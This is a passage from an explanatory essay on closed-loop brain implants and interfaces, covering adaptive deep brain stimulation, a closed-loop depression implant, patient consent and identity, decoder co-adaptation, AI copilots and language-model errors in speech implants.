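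Trials rarely examine such questions. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices, most of them for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or tremor. Only one included a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. The others mostly mentioned ethics to confirm that a review board had approved the study. Leaving ethics out of a clinical paper isn't necessarily careless, since researchers can discuss autonomy elsewhere, as Muñoz's interviewees did. But only 15 studies measured quality of life after treatment, and none examined whether the device affected patients' sense of identity. These gaps matter more, because only the trials could have supplied the measurements. ADAPT-PD measured quality of life, which didn't change.

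### Controllers that learn

Haag and colleagues attribute some of the ethical problems of closed loops to their reliance on artificial intelligence, but neither of Medtronic's adaptive modes learns. A clinician can read the thresholds and limits, work out how strong the current will be at any level of beta power, and change a setting if she dislikes the result. A learned controller would replace the thresholds with a neural network whose many weights come from training. It could use several signals at once and choose where, how and how strongly to stimulate, but nobody could predict its behaviour by reading a few settings.

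Rajesh Rao, one of the BrainNet researchers, proposed a design of this kind in 2019 and called it a neural co-processor. One network takes in recorded brain activity and produces a pattern of stimulation. To train it, engineers need to know how a small change in the stimulation would change the result, and they can't calculate that from the brain directly. They therefore stimulate in many different ways, record what happens, and train a second network, the emulator, to predict the outcome. They then connect the two networks, compare the predicted result with the one they want, and adjust the first network's weights to reduce the error:

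w ← w − η × (∂E/∂y) × (∂y/∂s) × (∂s/∂w)

Here w is a weight in the first network, η sets the size of each adjustment, s is the stimulation, y is the predicted result and E is the error. The emulator supplies the middle term, ∂y/∂s, the rate at which the predicted result changes with the stimulation. Because the brain changes in response to the device, engineers have to keep updating both networks.

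Rao and his colleagues tested this co-processor on a deliberately damaged computer model of the brain areas that control grasping. It learned to restore much of the simulated movement. Doing this in a real patient would be much harder, partly because training the emulator means trying stimulation patterns that might be useless or unpleasant. Koeglsperger and colleagues list AI-driven control among the longer-term goals for Parkinson's disease, and suggest that models trained outside the implant could first help combine several biomarkers.

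The network learns to reduce whatever error its designers give it. For a hand paralysed by a stroke, the error could be the distance between the hand and the cup the patient is reaching for. She can see whether the device is doing what she wants. Treating Parkinson's disease involves trade-offs, because a current that steadies the hands may also slur speech. Suppose one setting leaves a patient with a tremor of 2 and slurring of 6 on some scale, and another leaves her with 5 and 1. If the error is the sum of the two, the second setting has the lower error, 6 against 8. If tremor is given three times the weight, the first has the lower error, 12 against 16. A watchmaker and a teacher might reasonably choose different weights, but an engineer could fix them for both before either had the implant.

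One remedy is to let patients' own ratings define the error. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that patients can reliably guide the programming of their stimulators with simple rating scales. But stimulation can also change the person doing the rating. The man who squatted in a corner rated his mood far better on the setting that made him do it. A controller trained to improve that rating would have learned to keep the setting, and the danger would be greater in a device meant to treat mood. Limits on the current would have prevented this only if a clinician already knew that the setting was harmful. It would be safer to ask patients for ratings while the adaptive mode is paused, so that they judge the past week in a state that the controller did not choose.

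## A depression implant whose pulses the patient cannot feel

A doctor can see a patient's hand shake but mostly has to ask whether a patient is depressed, which makes depression harder to treat with a closed loop than Parkinson's disease. Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) built such a loop for one woman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and describe it in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*. Her implant sends up to 300 short bursts of current into her brain every day, and she can't feel any of them.

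The patient was a 36-year-old woman who had had severe depression since childhood. Several combinations of antidepressants had failed, and so had electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors use an electric current to cause a seizure.

### Ten days of mapping

Earlier researchers had usually put electrodes in the same place in every patient and left the current on day and night. Krystal, Chang and colleagues give the results of the two largest trials comparing this approach with sham stimulation in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. In one, with 29 patients, 20% responded to the real current and 14% to the sham. In the other, with 90 patients, 20% responded to the real current and 17% to the sham, and the researchers stopped the trial halfway because it was unlikely to succeed. Depression varies a great deal from person to person, so one explanation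 for these results is that the best place to stimulate varies too.

Scangos and colleagues therefore searched for the right place in their patient's own brain. They put ten thin electrodes into regions on both sides of her brain that deal with emotion, memory and reward. For ten days she did things likely to change her mood, such as watching films, using social media and recalling events from her life, and filled in rating scales 335 times. The researchers sorted her ratings into severe and mild states, then used 35 recordings of her brain at rest, each 15 minutes long, to train a model to tell the two states apart.

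The model needed only gamma power in the amygdala to identify her state correctly 77% of the time on recordings it had not trained on. Gamma power is the strength of fast brain rhythms above about 30 cycles a second, and the amygdala is a small structure on each side of the brain that is important in emotion.

The researchers also stimulated the regions one after another and asked how she felt. Stimulating the right ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, worked best and eased her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials. They had brain recordings for only five trials. Gamma power in the amygdala fell in the two where she felt better and in none of the others. This fits the idea that the current acts on the same circuit that produces the gamma signal, but it is very little evidence for it.

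### Six seconds at a time

The surgeons removed the ten electrodes and later implanted the RNS System, the epilepsy device. One of its two leads records from the amygdala and the other stimulates the ventral striatum. For the first two and a half months the device only recorded, while the researchers tuned the detector. The detector fires when gamma activity crosses a threshold within a two-second window, and over two months it fired 468 times a day on average.

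To choose a dose, the researchers then compared bursts of 6, 12, 18 and 36 seconds, keeping the total stimulation time the same. Bursts of 6 seconds at 1 milliampere eased the patient's symptoms, and she couldn't tell when the current was on. The researchers wanted bursts she couldn't feel because noticing one might interrupt whatever she was doing. When they doubled the current or moved it to neighbouring contacts, she noticed it, and in some trials the treatment worked less well.

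On day 74 the researchers connected detection to stimulation, so that each detection triggered one burst. They capped the bursts at 300 a day, or 30 minutes of current, because stimulation in the evening disturbed the patient's sleep. The count reset at 7:00 each morning. The device reached the cap on 81% of days, at 19:40 on average, so on those days it delivered about one burst every two and a half minutes and then none until the next morning.

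Because of the cap, she received the same 30 minutes of current on four days out of five however she felt, and her brain signal affected only how those minutes were spread over the day. A simple timer might have worked as well, but a study of one patient can't show whether it would.

### How much her mood improved

Her scores fell quickly, and on all three scales a lower number is better:

| Scale | Before | After |
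|---|---|---|
| Montgomery–Åsberg scale | 33 | 14 after 12 days, below 10 some months later |
| Six-question Hamilton scale | 12 | 1 the next morning |
| Her own mark for how depressed she felt | 77 | 23 the next morning |

A score below 10 on the first scale counts as remission. Only about 3.5% of people with treatment-resistant depression reach remission within a year on ordinary treatment, so coincidence is unlikely. But the comparison between the week before and the week after is weaker than it looks, because it compares only two or three ratings with about 30.

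Scangos and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They had only one patient. She didn't know where or how strongly they were stimulating, but the clinicians sometimes did, and their hopes may have affected her. She may also have felt something other than a mood change during the tests and taken it as a sign that the treatment was working. They say the study was meant to show that the treatment can be built, not whether it is effective.

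The patient could not feel the bursts, so she had no repeated cue to expect improvement, as she would have if she had felt a tingle each time the device acted. This strengthens the result somewhat, but she could still have improved because she expected the treatment as a whole to help. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to replace the closed loop with a sham for a while without telling her, and they report no such period.

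### Later trials

That test is now part of the trial, which is called PReSiDio. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a final stage in which each participant receives three treatments in random order without knowing which is which: stimulation triggered by the brain signal, bursts at fixed times, and a sham. The fixed-time bursts would answer the doubt about the timer. At a meeting summarised in *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, the psychiatrist Andrew Krystal reported that in the first four participants his team could repeatedly produce an immediate improvement from at least one site. The slides by Krystal and colleagues list six participants but give no outcome scores. The trial was still recruiting in August 2026, according to the registry entry in DataLookout's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major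 Depression*.

A team at Zhejiang University in China reported more dramatic results in November 2026. All six of its patients responded to a closed-loop system and five went into remission, within one to eight weeks, according to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026). The team had no control group and has published no paper, and its leader founded the company that is bringing the system to market. The best evidence comes from a 30-year-old woman who had been depressed for about eight years. Her symptoms changed markedly when the team switched the stimulation off and eased when they switched it back on, though she may well have known whether it was on.

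At Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, 26 people with severe depression received ordinary stimulation, without a loop, for at least six months. Half improved significantly, according to Neuroscience News, and nine became nearly free of symptoms, according to HealthDay. The patients then had two weeks of real and two weeks of sham stimulation. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* describes this design, but the researchers left the results of the comparison for a separate paper. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* that theta, a slow rhythm at the stimulated site, rose and fell with the patients' anxiety from moment to moment. A future loop could use theta as its trigger, so the signal that works may well differ between patients or between sites.

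### Consenting to a rule

Someone who takes an antidepressant pill knows she has taken it and can skip tomorrow's. The UCSF patient doesn't feel each stimulation or decide whether to have it. She agreed to a rule under which the device stimulates for six seconds whenever the signal crosses a threshold, up to 300 times a day.

People already consent to rules of this kind. A heart pacemaker acts many thousands of times a day on a rule a cardiologist has set, and nobody thinks its owner should approve each beat. But the depression implant, unlike a pacemaker, acts on its owner's mood, which affects their opinion of the implant.

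To give informed consent to the rule that controls her implant, a patient needs to know the trigger, the dose and the cap, who can change them, and whether they would tell her. Being told about changes matters more here than with a stimulator that tingles, because a patient who can't feel the bursts can't notice a hundred extra ones or a change in the signal that triggers them. The device counts its own detections, so her doctors could easily show her the daily number and any change to the settings. This would give her some of the information she misses because the current is too low to feel.

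She cannot feel the bursts, but she can still judge their effects by whether she sleeps, gets through a working day, or spends the evening going over the same thoughts. The daily cap exists because evening stimulation disturbed her sleep.

Judging by effects is sometimes too slow, though. *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports on ten people who received continuous stimulation for 24 weeks. Nine responded and seven reached remission. The researchers could also record brain activity in six participants, and they trained a model to tell a sick state from a recovered one. One participant improved and then relapsed, and the relapse appeared in the brain signal five weeks before it appeared in the weekly depression score. When doctors raised the voltage, the signal moved towards recovery within a week, while the scores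 showed no consistent change. A patient asked after a week whether a new setting helps may therefore be unable to tell. Pausing the current would tell her more, but it could bring the depression back, which is dangerous for someone whom nothing else has helped.

She also consents to depending on the device. Fleeting and colleagues write that after a trial ends, insurers may refuse to pay for an experimental implant, the manufacturer may stop making parts or go out of business, and a patient who was well may fall ill again because nobody will replace a battery. In a nationally representative survey they cite, 77% of respondents disagreed that participants alone should be responsible for maintaining a device that helps them.

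A depression implant can also be designed so that the patient controls when it acts. Motif Neurotech, a company in Houston, has FDA permission to test a blueberry-sized stimulator in about ten people. They would operate it by wearing a special cap, perhaps for several sessions a day of 10 to 20 minutes each, according to Popular Science's *A brain implant to treat depression gets FDA greenlight to start trials*. Someone using this device would know when it was acting and could choose not to wear the cap. They would also have to remember to put it on, and severe depression makes that kind of effort hard.

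### A patient who asked for more

Other patients have felt the effects of their stimulator and wanted more. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and his colleagues Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a man with a stimulator for obsessive–compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. To adjust it, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him each time how happy and how anxious he felt. The man became happier as the voltage rose, until the happiness overwhelmed him at the highest setting. They agreed on a lower setting that controlled his anxiety. The next day he asked Synofzik to turn it up a little so that he would feel somewhat happier over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and explained the risks, and the man accepted this.

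Synofzik had good reasons. The treatment had already met its goal, and a patient who becomes elated may lose the judgment he needs to notice that something is wrong. More current also doesn't always bring more benefit. Fleeting and colleagues report preliminary findings that stimulating the brain's depression circuit helped people who were very depressed beforehand but caused depression in people who had not been depressed.

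But the refusal isn't obviously right. If someone on antidepressants says that he is no longer ill but still feels flat, a doctor may well raise the dose. The man had also shown sound judgment, since he found the highest setting too much and didn't ask for it. He wanted a small increase that a doctor could have reversed the next day. The better case for refusing is that neither of them knew where to stop. Treatment for anxiety has an endpoint, because eventually there is little anxiety left to remove, but there is no similar point at which a person is happy enough.

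Some researchers use patients' preferences to choose the settings. Lampert and colleagues compare their method to "trying on glasses", because the patient compares each setting with the one before while an algorithm chooses what to try next. Unlike someone choosing glasses, who can check her choice against an eye chart, the patient has only her mood to go by. The UCSF researchers also took their patient's preference into account, choosing a site she found pleasurable and energising, but they measured her symptoms too and kept her unaware of which setting was on.

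A patient who likes her setting may not want to give it up. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024) lists an Australian study of ten people who had psychiatric symptoms after stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The Australian study's title quotes a patient: "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down."

### Which state should decide

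In 2004, the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a man with severe Parkinson's disease who could move well with deep brain stimulation but became manic on it. He believed he was a great man, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts. Drugs for mania didn't help. When his doctors reduced the stimulation, the mania stopped, but he lost the ability to move and was confined to bed. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but clear-headed, or in a psychiatric hospital, manic but able to move. His doctors considered him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose to have the stimulation and live in the hospital.

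A patient's choice without stimulation should not always be final, even though no device has influenced it. With her implant off, a depressed patient may refuse treatment because she is sure that nothing will ever help her. That certainty is a symptom of depression, so always following her unstimulated choice could leave her untreated because of the illness itself.

The Dutch patient's unstimulated choice counted because he could understand both options, see that they applied to him and weigh them. Doctors apply this same test to any patient, whether or not her brain is being stimulated. A depressed person may pass it only with the current on.

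The Dutch solution is still awkward, because the patient chose while competent to spend the rest of his life in a state that made him incompetent. If he later said, while manic, that he hated the hospital, his doctors would have to choose between his present wish and his earlier decision. They could switch the stimulation off from time to time and ask him again, but each time he would have to lie immobile to give a competent answer.

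Sometimes the patient passes the test in both states but wants different things in each. It then seems reasonable to follow the patient's present wish about anything easy to reverse, such as a small change of setting, and to ask for agreement in both states before removing an implant or selling a house. When the patient makes the same choice in both states, there is little reason to doubt it. If Synofzik's patient had still wanted to be a little happier after an hour with the stimulator off, his request would have been harder to attribute to the stimulation.

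Patients with an automatic implant can't switch so neatly between stimulated and unstimulated states. The UCSF patient usually receives no stimulation from the evening until seven the next morning, but her depression doesn't seem to return every night. Her morning mood therefore still partly reflects the previous day's stimulation, and she would have to leave the device off for much longer to find out what she would think without it.

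### Does it help to know where a mood comes from?

A patient who can't choose her mood might still correct for it by discounting the judgments she makes while the implant is lifting it. A famous psychology result once suggested that people do this easily.

In *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people use their mood as information. On this view, people judge how satisfied they are with their lives by how they feel at that moment, rather than by adding up the evidence. A mood with an irrelevant cause misleads them, but it should stop doing so once they recognize the cause. To test this, interviewers telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked about their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer, who pretended to be calling from another city, first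 asked about the weather.

Asking about the weather raised satisfaction on rainy days and changed little on sunny ones. Schwarz and Clore thought that people look for explanations of a bad mood but not of a good one. If so, knowing the source would protect a patient whose stimulator made her gloomy, but would help much less when it made her cheerful, which is what a depression implant is meant to do.

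The result has not held up well. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine new tests of whether mood affects how people judge their lives, with larger samples than the original. They found small effects at most and often none. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless had earlier compared a very large number of American survey answers with that day's weather and found no reliable sign that sunshine made people more satisfied.

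These failures suggest that a passing mood hardly changes what people say about their lives, which would leave little for knowledge of its source to correct. They don't show that such knowledge is useless. The small effect is mildly reassuring about slight changes of mood, but we can infer little from it about the UCSF patient, whose rating of how depressed she felt dropped from 77 to 23 overnight, a far bigger change than a sunny morning brings. The result may also not carry over to choices about money or a new relationship, which people make once and perhaps quickly, whereas they have thought about their satisfaction with life for years.

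Stimulation can also act on a choice at the moment someone makes it. Fleeting and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine people with Parkinson's disease played a betting card game. Whenever theta activity in the subthalamic nucleus crossed a threshold, the device stimulated for one second. The players took fewer risks than without stimulation. Being cautious with cards does no harm, and the players had agreed to take part, but the experiment shows that a closed loop can shift people's decisions in a particular direction within seconds.

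Knowing that an implant sometimes makes things look better than they are would not be enough to correct for it. Suppose that a woman with the implant rates a job offer at 8 out of 10. If the device added two points today, she should treat the offer as a 6. If it added none, taking off two points would lead her to undervalue a good job. She needs to know how much the device has changed this judgment, and with 300 unfelt bursts a day she can't even tell whether one has just occurred. Putting the decision off for a week may be the best she can do.

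It isn't clear that she should correct for the implant. Before the treatment, depression may have made every offer look like a 2. If the implant has only removed that distortion, the 8 is the sounder judgment, and discounting it would move her back toward the distorted one.

### Feeling like oneself

Patients disagree about whether a mood that depends on a stimulator is really theirs. Philosophers call this a question of authenticity, a word they use in at least two senses. On one view, each person has a true self to discover, and a treatment is authentic if it uncovers that self. On another, people create themselves through what they choose and endorse, so a changed person can be authentic if she endorses the change.

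Some patients report feeling less like themselves. In 2006, Michael Schüpbach and his colleagues described people with Parkinson's disease who moved far better after surgery but were unhappy. Some said they felt like a machine or no longer recognised themselves. Starke and colleagues list a study of 17 Parkinson's patients titled *I Miss Being Me*. They also list a 2016 study by Eran Klein and colleagues of 15 people with depression or obsessive–compulsive disorder. One participant had begun to wonder what came from their own self, what from the depression and what from the stimulator.

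Others say that stimulation made them feel like themselves again. Fleeting and colleagues describe a study in which people with Parkinson's disease found that it restored qualities they valued most in themselves, a benefit that the usual questionnaires don't measure. In *Becoming More Oneself?*, Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people treated for obsessive–compulsive disorder, many of whom felt more like themselves. A review from December 2025, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, concludes that changes of personality or identity are uncommon and usually mild, and that many patients attribute them to getting better.

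Nobody knows how common each reaction is in depression. Starke and colleagues found 36 interview studies of people who use neurotechnology, only four of which concerned depression. The interviewers mostly asked how well the devices worked and neglected agency and identity.

The UCSF patient, whom the press calls Sarah, says in The Swaddle's *Brain Implant Offers Hope For Treatment‑Resistant Depression* that the device "augments the therapy and self-care I've learned". She doesn't describe herself as a different person. The dark thoughts still come, "but it's just…poof…the cycle stops." On her account, the implant keeps old thoughts from taking over rather than supplying new ones, which leaves her free to think about something else.

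Her description fits an argument that the philosopher Walter Glannon and others have made for stimulation in psychiatry. Besides making people sad, severe depression takes away their interest in things that used to give them reasons to act, so they can't properly weigh a job, a friendship or a treatment. A current that lifts the depression bypasses a patient's reasoning in the sense that it doesn't persuade her of anything. But it may also restore her ability to reason about her own life, so that she can judge the treatment better than she could before it began.

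The argument is good, but a patient's gratitude can't prove that it applies to her. In Mele's thought experiment, brainwashers turn Beth into a tireless worker, and she also approves of her new values.

A better sign of restored judgment is that the patient can see reasons on both sides. A recovered patient should be able to recognise bad news as bad, name something she dislikes about the implant and imagine circumstances in which she would have it switched off. All of this may be difficult for someone whom the current has merely made happy. Synofzik's patient passed a test of this kind when he found the highest voltage too much.

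Comparing Sarah with her earlier self is of limited use because she had been depressed since childhood and had no healthy adult self to return to. A man who develops Parkinson's disease at 60, by contrast, can say whether stimulation has made him more like the person he was at 50, and his wife can say whether she agrees. If the treatment keeps working, Sarah will have to find out, with the implant on, what she is like when she is well.

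## Decoders and neurofeedback that change the brain they read

A read-out interface sends no current into the brain, but it can still change the brain because users must learn to control it. A user moving a cursor sees it miss its target and tries again a little differently. Over days of practice, her neurons come to fire in patterns that move the cursor well. Engineers usually adjust the decoder over the same period because the recorded signals drift. They call this mutual change co-adaptation. The user gets only visual feedback from the interface, but the decoder's designer still influences which patterns her brain settles on.

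### Two learners and one error

Engineers often treat co-adaptation as two learners reducing the same error. Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013) simulated a brain and a decoder this way in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, and performance improved as both adapted.

The idea also works with one number for each learner. Suppose a user intends to move a cursor by 1 unit. Her neurons produce a signal e, and the decoder multiplies it by a gain d, so the cursor moves by ed. The error is (ed − 1)². Producing a strong signal also takes effort, so the cost to her is

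(ed − 1)² + 0.1e²

where 0.1 is the weight she gives to effort. To find her best signal for a given gain, we set the derivative with respect to e to zero:

2d(ed − 1) + 0.2e = 0, so e = d / (d² + 0.1)

| Decoder gain (d) | Her best signal (e) | Cursor movement (ed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

When the gain rises from 1 to 2, her signal falls by almost half, although she intends the same movement. She produces the same signal at a gain of 0.1 as at a gain of 1, but at 0.1 this is because the cursor hardly responds, so trying harder isn't worth the effort.

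Suppose the decoder also adapts, with a similar cost, (ed − 1)² + 0.1d², that discourages large gains. If the gain starts at 2, her signal is 0.49. The best gain for that signal is 1.44, and she responds by raising her signal to 0.66. The gain then falls to 1.23 and her signal rises to 0.76. Eventually both settle at 0.95, and the cursor moves by 0.9.

If an engineer then raises the decoder's penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, the gain settles at 0.63 and the user's signal at 1.26, a third stronger than before. The user is now working harder because the engineer changed one number in the software without telling her. Real interfaces record from many neurons, and nobody knows exactly what a brain minimises, but animal experiments confirm that the decoder shapes neural activity.

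### Lasting changes in monkeys

Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, fitted a decoder once, while two monkeys were moving their arms, and then kept it fixed. The monkeys had to steer a cursor to one of eight targets using the activity of 15 neurons in one animal and 10 in the other. In the longest experiment, which lasted 19 days, accuracy improved until about day 8 and then stayed stable. By then the monkey could steer well from the first minutes of a session, as one would expect if it had stored the skill.

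While the monkey was learning, the pattern of preferred directions across the group, meaning the direction for which each neuron fired fastest, kept shifting. Between days 9 and 19, 14 of the 15 neurons kept the same preferred direction. Accuracy depended on the whole group, since removing three randomly chosen neurons from the decoder cut it by more than half.

Ganguly and Carmena then shuffled the weights so that the decoder no longer reflected how the monkey moved its arm. With 41 neurons and a few days of practice, the monkey still reached the target on 94% of trials. The brain can therefore learn a more or less arbitrary rule, as long as the rule stays the same. When the researchers refitted the decoder every day, performance varied and no stable pattern emerged.

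The same neurons helped to control the arm for most of the day, and their preferred directions during arm movements didn't change, so the interface didn't necessarily rewire the monkeys in a general way. One monkey also learned a second decoder in four days without losing the first, and nine of its 15 neurons had different preferred directions depending on which decoder was running.

According to *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, though, monkeys that had learned a new decoder produced different neural activity when they went back to a familiar one. Most of the difference was in aspects of the activity that had no effect on the cursor, so the monkeys still performed well and the change wasn't noticeable from the cursor alone.

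Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on Ganguly and Carmena's paper, questioned how researchers should measure a neuron's preferred direction while an animal uses an interface. The software computes the cursor's movement from the neurons' firing, so the calculation itself creates some relation between firing and movement. Ganguly and Carmena had partly guarded against this by also measuring preferred directions relative to the target, and they found the same stabilisation. The monkeys' rapid recall each morning doesn't depend on measuring preferred directions.

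A fixed decoder isn't practical for patients, because electrodes lose some neurons and pick up others over time. Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, adapted the decoder to improve monkeys' early performance and to compensate for changes in the recordings. The monkeys still developed a lasting skill, which became more resistant to interference from using an arm at the same time. According to one reader's 2015 notes on the paper, neurons were more likely to change their preferred direction if the first decoder had assigned them a wrong one. If so, errors in the first decoder helped determine which neurons changed.

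### What a decoder can't teach in an afternoon

Neurons in the same area share inputs, so their firing tends to rise and fall in a limited number of combinations. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, measured these combinations in two monkeys at the start of each day. About ten combinations described most of the shared activity in the 85 to 91 signals they recorded.

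Sadtler and colleagues then changed the decoder in one of two ways. Some new decoders used the monkey's existing patterns of neural activity but linked them to different cursor movements. Others required the neurons to fire in combinations they did not normally produce. Over a few hundred trials, the monkeys largely regained control with the first type (42 sessions) but mostly failed with the second (54 sessions). When the researchers restored the original decoder, the monkeys that had adapted were briefly worse at using it, a sign that they had learned. Both kinds of change disrupted control equally at first, so initial difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

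The limit depends partly on time. Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, report that animals can learn the harder kind of decoder over several days, and that they produce new patterns of activity. Over such periods, the neurons the decoder uses change differently from their immediate neighbours. The learning also involves regions the electrodes don't reach. Animals fail to learn if researchers block plasticity in the striatum, a deep structure that helps to form habits.

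### Steering a person's learning

People improve in a similar way. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes T18, a paralysed man in the BrainGate trial who types by attempting finger movements. With practice, his typing speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110. The researchers recalibrated the decoder every day to offset drift, but they kept its design fixed and its accuracy hardly changed, so most of the gain seems to have come from him.

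Some engineers now want to design decoders that guide this learning. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) points out that a decoder fitted to a beginner's poor signals can hold the beginner back. It proposes a method that gives more weight to the user's better signals and encourages her to produce signals that are easier to tell apart.

Maneeshika Madduri, Amy Orsborn, Sam Burden and colleagues at the University of Washington used game theory to predict the behavior that a user and decoder would settle into. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes their experiment. Volunteers wore electrodes on the forearm and moved a cursor by contracting muscles, so the interface read muscle signals, not brain signals. Both the user and the decoder adapted, and each had a cost function much like those in the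 example above. The decoder's settings affected both how well people followed the target and how they used their muscles. A decoder that recalibrated too quickly interfered with the user's learning, according to Orange's *Co-adaptation: when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*.

Burden suggests that in rehabilitation, an interface could draw out muscle activity that "might be hard to command or instruct somebody to do". This would be valuable to a stroke patient who can't follow the instruction "relax your forearm but lift your wrist". The same method can change what someone's body does without her being told what the change is.

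Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that the experiment can't show how the user changed. Madduri and colleagues estimated each person's strategy from the relation between what she saw on the screen and what her muscles did, but the decoder's changes also altered what she saw. Waggoner proves that a user with a fixed strategy and one with a shifting strategy can produce identical estimates, and adds that a fixed strategy could also look as if it had changed. The table above is similarly ambiguous, because a signal of 0.91 could come from a user who has nearly reached her target or from one who has nearly given up.

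The objection limits claims about the user's goals and how she learns, but not the finding that the settings affect how the user and decoder behave together. It applies less to the work of Ganguly and Carmena, who kept the decoder fixed while the neurons changed. Waggoner suggests making small random changes to the decoder to separate the user's response from the effects of the loop.

The research has commercial uses. Meta, which sells a wristband that reads muscle signals, helped fund the Washington study, and Orsborn is a scientific adviser to Meta's research division. When Ganguly and Carmena replaced a familiar decoder with one that had predicted arm movements equally well, the monkeys' performance dropped. People who have spent a year adapting to one company's decoder may likewise find it hard to switch to another's.

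### Copilots that finish a movement

An AI copilot predicts what the user is trying to do and helps them do it. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues (2025) tested copilots with an EEG interface, whose signal is noisy. With the copilot, a participant with paralysis did almost four times as well at moving a cursor to targets. He also used a robotic arm to move coloured blocks to particular places, which he couldn't do without the copilot, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

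This is a large benefit, though blocks and targets are easy cases for a copilot because there are few things the user could want. A simple way to share control shows what happens when the guess is wrong. Let u be the movement the decoder reads from the user, a the movement the copilot recommends, and α the copilot's share:

movement = (1 − α)u + αa

Suppose the user wants a blue block on the right, but her signal is weak, so u = 0.2. The copilot has wrongly predicted that she wants the red block on the left, so a = −1, and its share is 0.3. The movement is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.16, so the arm goes left. To move it right, she has to raise her signal above 0.43, more than twice its current strength, which will be hardest for users with the weakest signals. Lee's copilots are more sophisticated than this formula, but any system that blends two sources of control has to give one more weight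 when they conflict.

If an arm controlled jointly by a decoder and a copilot went the wrong way, the user couldn't tell from watching it whether the decoder had misread her or the copilot had outweighed her. She can correct a misreading by trying the movement differently, but she can correct an unhelpful copilot only by reducing its share of control. An interface could show the two contributions as separate arrows on a screen.

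Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) worry that such a system could steer a paralysed person's choices towards outcomes that benefit someone else, without her noticing. They argue that users are vulnerable because they can't easily observe how software interprets their signals. This is convincing when the user has no firm preference. If she wants a drink and doesn't care which, an arm that always drifts towards one brand would feel helpful, but if she wants water and the arm brings her cola, she will notice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that current models can't read arbitrary thoughts, but a biased copilot would need only an ambiguous signal to steer her choice.

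A copilot may also weaken the skill it assists. In the earlier example with a gain of 1, suppose the copilot always supplies half of the movement. The user's best signal then drops from 0.91 to 0.45, because the error that used to make her try harder is mostly gone. If the copilot fails, she will be out of practice. Whether this happens with real copilots is unknown, and many patients would gladly accept some loss of skill in return for the help.

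### Probable words

In a speech implant, a language model helps determine the decoded words, so the speaker's neural signals have to outweigh its predictions if she wants to say something unusual.

Suppose a woman with a speech implant tries to say "I feel old". Based on her neural signals alone, "old" scores 0.6 and "cold" scores 0.4. In the language model, "cold" is four times as likely as "old" after "I feel". The decoder multiplies the two scores for each word, giving 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "old" and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for "cold". The screen shows "I feel cold", so a nurse brings her a blanket.

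Without the language model, the error might have been a garbled word, and the nurse would have asked again. The model turns the error into a sensible sentence that only the woman herself has reason to question. This risk is greatest for people with something unexpected to say.

*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, warns that one error can lead to others because the language model interprets each word using the words around it. A decoder that updates itself can also make an error more likely to recur. If it takes "I feel cold" as a correct label and retrains on it, it will be more likely to decode "cold" the next time she tries to say "old". The review recommends cautious updates that account for the decoder's uncertainty, partly for this reason and partly because rapid updates can disrupt what the user has learned. It also cites models of co-adaptation which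 suggest that a decoder the user can learn to control steadily is sometimes better than the one that is most accurate on recorded data.

### Seeing and correcting an error

Someone who uses a speech implant has an advantage over someone who reads a chatbot's answer, because she can compare the sentence on the screen with what she meant to say. The blind man who asked an app about mould on his cheese had nothing to compare the answer with. To use this advantage, the implant user needs to see the sentence before other people act on it and be able to change it.

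Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that a man with ALS, known as T15, could communicate through an implant with 97.5% accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. He spoke at about 32 words a minute, so about one word would be wrong every 75 seconds. A listener may stop expecting mistakes at that rate, even though they are still frequent enough to matter.

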